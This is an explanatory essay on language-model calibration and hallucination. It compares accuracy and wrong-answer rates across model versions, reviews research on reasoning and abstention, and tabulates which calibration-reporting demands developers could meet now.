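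A more accurate model can also give more wrong answers. Anthropic found that Opus 5's accuracy on the public AA-Omniscience questions was 11% higher than that of its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and that its rate of wrong answers was 6% higher. If those are percentage points, the newer model answered about 17 more questions in every 100, a net gain of 11 right answers and six wrong ones. If each wrong answer cancels out one right answer, its score rose by five points. But a user who needs to be 90% sure should count each wrong answer nine times as heavily as a right one. On that measure the score fell by 43 points, so waiting for the newer model would have left this user worse off.

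Sources disagree about whether longer reasoning reduces hallucination. OpenAI says that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less than earlier models, especially when it reasons. Yona and colleagues cite several studies in which extended reasoning increased hallucination and made models less likely to abstain. They suggest that training for persistence leads a model to finish its line of reasoning when it should stop.

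Kalai and colleagues add that a model doesn't have to be highly capable to know its limits, and that being calibrated takes much less computation than being accurate. In their example, a small model that knows no Māori can simply say it doesn't know when asked a question in Māori, whereas a model that knows some Māori has to work out how confident to be. The example shows why size alone won't solve the problem, but the assistants people use know a little about almost everything, so they face the harder task of judging their confidence.

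### What happens if nobody measures

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense think waiting will do harm. "Training optimizes what we measure", they write, and since developers generally don't measure calibration, ordinary training will go on degrading it. They also point out that developers use language models to write training data, so one model's confident errors can spread to the next. Developers use language models to grade other models too, and a badly calibrated grader can distort the rankings that guide development.

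The conditions for such a spread exist. Anthropic says that Opus 5's training data included synthetic data generated by other models, though this doesn't show that the data carried confident errors. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense ran no experiments of their own, and the results of experiments on fine-tuning are more mixed than their forecast. Post-training often made calibration worse than in the base model, but further training sometimes left it unchanged or improved it. The evidence for a loss of calibration during post-training is stronger than the evidence for a steady decline from one generation to the next.

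A developer could settle much of this easily. Anthropic already interviews versions of its models at regular intervals during post-training to learn how they view their own circumstances. If it also asked each version a fixed set of graded questions, with a stated confidence for each answer, the results would show at which stage calibration worsens and whether later stages repair it. Comparing successive models in the same way would test whether calibration improves with capability, as those who favor waiting expect, or declines for lack of attention. Outsiders can't check which is happening for most assistants because the developers don't publish the numbers, so waiting to see whether calibration improves is a poor reason to postpone reporting.

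### Which demands developers can meet

The table sorts five possible demands by whether an outsider could tell that a developer had met them. "Feasible now" means published methods are good enough to comply and to check. "Feasible in part" means the methods work for only some kinds of question, or the available measure is easy to game. "Awaiting research" means there is no agreed way to decide whether a developer has complied.

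Making "I don't know" score higher than a wrong guess takes only a change in the scoring rule. Kalai and colleagues also want partial credit for appropriate expressions of uncertainty, which is harder because a grader has to decide whether a hedge was appropriate. Many tests use language models as graders, and Kalai and colleagues note that these graders sometimes mark long, wrong answers as correct, even in mathematics.

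A demand that assistants flag doubtful claims by default should apply to factual claims, not to fiction or brainstorming. Hochul objected that New York's bill would have covered artistic work that nobody intends as fact, and Yona and colleagues exclude creative tasks from their proposal. Marking only the doubtful parts of an answer also partly addresses the worry that users prefer decisive answers.

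| Demand | Readiness | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Publish calibration on short-answer tests | Feasible now | The tests already produce a verdict for each answer, so developers only have to collect a confidence. They should publish the prompt and a measure of discrimination too, because wording shifts the numbers and a constant confidence can look well calibrated. |
| Stop grading guesses above "I don't know" | Feasible now | A penalty for wrong answers is enough, and AA-Omniscience already has one. The people who run the main tests have to make the change. Partial credit for hedged answers needs more reliable graders. |
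| Report faithfulness | Feasible in part | Developers can sample short answers repeatedly and compare the agreement with the wording. But different measures of a model's own uncertainty disagree, and an assistant that always sounds half sure can score 0.75 out of 1. |
| Flag doubtful claims by default | Feasible in part | Trained models can score encyclopedic claims usefully, even inside long replies. Current signals would still miss many errors and flag many right answers, and no reliable signal exists for advice. |
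| Give a percentage for every claim | Awaiting research | Many claims in a conversation have no verdict to compare with a percentage, and readers disagree about what a percentage measures. A developer could print the numbers tomorrow, but nobody could check most of them. |
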